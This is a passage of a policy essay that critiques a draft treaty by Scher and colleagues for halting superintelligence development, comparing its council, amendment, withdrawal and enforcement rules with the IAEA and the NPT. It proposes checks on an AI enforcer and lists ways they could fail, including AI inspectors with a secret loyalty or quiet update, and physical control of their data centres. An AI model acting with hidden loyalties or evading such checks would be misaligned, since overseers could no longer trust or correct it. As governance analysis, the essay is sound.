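Scher and colleagues say that their council emulates the Board of Governors, but the two would work very differently. The council must be unanimous, so the United States or China could veto a surprise inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Each would still be monitored at its declared data centres and spied on by the other. Other countries would have no veto unless the council admitted them as members.

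The amendment rule is the weakest of these limits. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that major revisions "require substantial support from the parties". But the text itself requires only consensus in the council, so two governments could rewrite the obligations of all the others. By contrast, in 1997 Germany, Japan and dozens of other states could make the IAEA's Secretariat bargain over each new power, because the Protocol could not bind them unless they signed it.

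Smaller changes could be made faster. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately alter the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is a sensible limit on emergency power, but nothing in the article prevents the Director-General from issuing a slightly different order on the thirty-first day, and a researcher might lose her job before the first order lapses.

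The agreement's withdrawal clause uses almost the same words as the NPT's, but gives a departing country much less freedom. The country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, whereas North Korea could leave the NPT and keep its reactor. Other parties could still attack the departing country if they believed it was building superintelligence. The agreement also has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as years of success in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions, but no article makes these conditions a test for ending the agreement.

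The enforcer would have no army. Its members could sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. The draft forbids using such attacks to change a government or take territory. The attacker must also publicly explain its purpose and say when it will stop. The council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto criticism of its own attacks.

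Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. Those strikes are also evidence against relying on force, because they left inspectors unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre could likewise destroy the chips and miss a copy of the model.

They admit that governments could misuse their scheme for authoritarian ends, but reply that without it, superintelligence would probably leave one to ten people with unrivalled power. That may be a good reason to prefer their scheme to an unregulated race, but it does not show that their council has enough checks on it.

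### What could replace the lost limits

| Substitute | Limit it would replace | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer's powers expire unless states renew them | The freedom to leave | Fear makes renewal automatic, or a cheat prepares for the day they lapse |
| Several rival governments must approve each forced entry or shutdown | Consent and political control | The rivals collude, or each protects itself with a veto |
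| One body inspects and another punishes | The agency's lack of force | The same governments control both |
| A court approves each forced entry | The right to refuse access | Judges cannot follow the technical evidence, or emergencies become routine |
| A ceiling on the enforcer's computing power | The budget | More efficient software does more work under the same ceiling |
| Fixed questions, open code and human staff who can stop an inspection | Professional norms | A secret loyalty, a quiet update, or staff who approve everything |

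Separating inspection from punishment has the best evidence behind it. In March 2003, IAEA inspectors could contradict the American case against Iraq because they did not work for the government that wanted to invade. An AI enforcer that both judged and punished would have a reason to defend its own mistakes.

Expiry dates are hard to combine with a promise to prevent every breach. The 2015 deal with Iran set time limits on its extra monitoring, and critics could ask what Iran would do once the limits expired. For an AI enforcer, renewal would work best if it required the votes of countries outside the governing council, since they would have the most to fear from abuse. The power to punish could also expire while the inspection mandate continued.

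Scher and colleagues suggest discouraging withdrawal through a more forceful kind of divided control, in which the United States and China could each permanently disable the other's large chip clusters. Mutual vulnerability might make both governments cautious, and Hatz cites an argument that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. But using the switch to stop a secret training run could also shut down hospitals and banks that depend on the same chips, and a hacker who stole control of it could disable the clusters too.

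Every substitute in the table also needs someone who can enforce it against the enforcer. Otherwise, a legal limit on a powerful enforcer could exist only on paper, as the inspectors' right to go anywhere in Iraq did after 1998. A government's veto would mean little if the enforcer could switch off that government's computers. Member governments would therefore need to keep some power that the enforcer couldn't take away, such as physical control of the data centres where its AI inspectors run.
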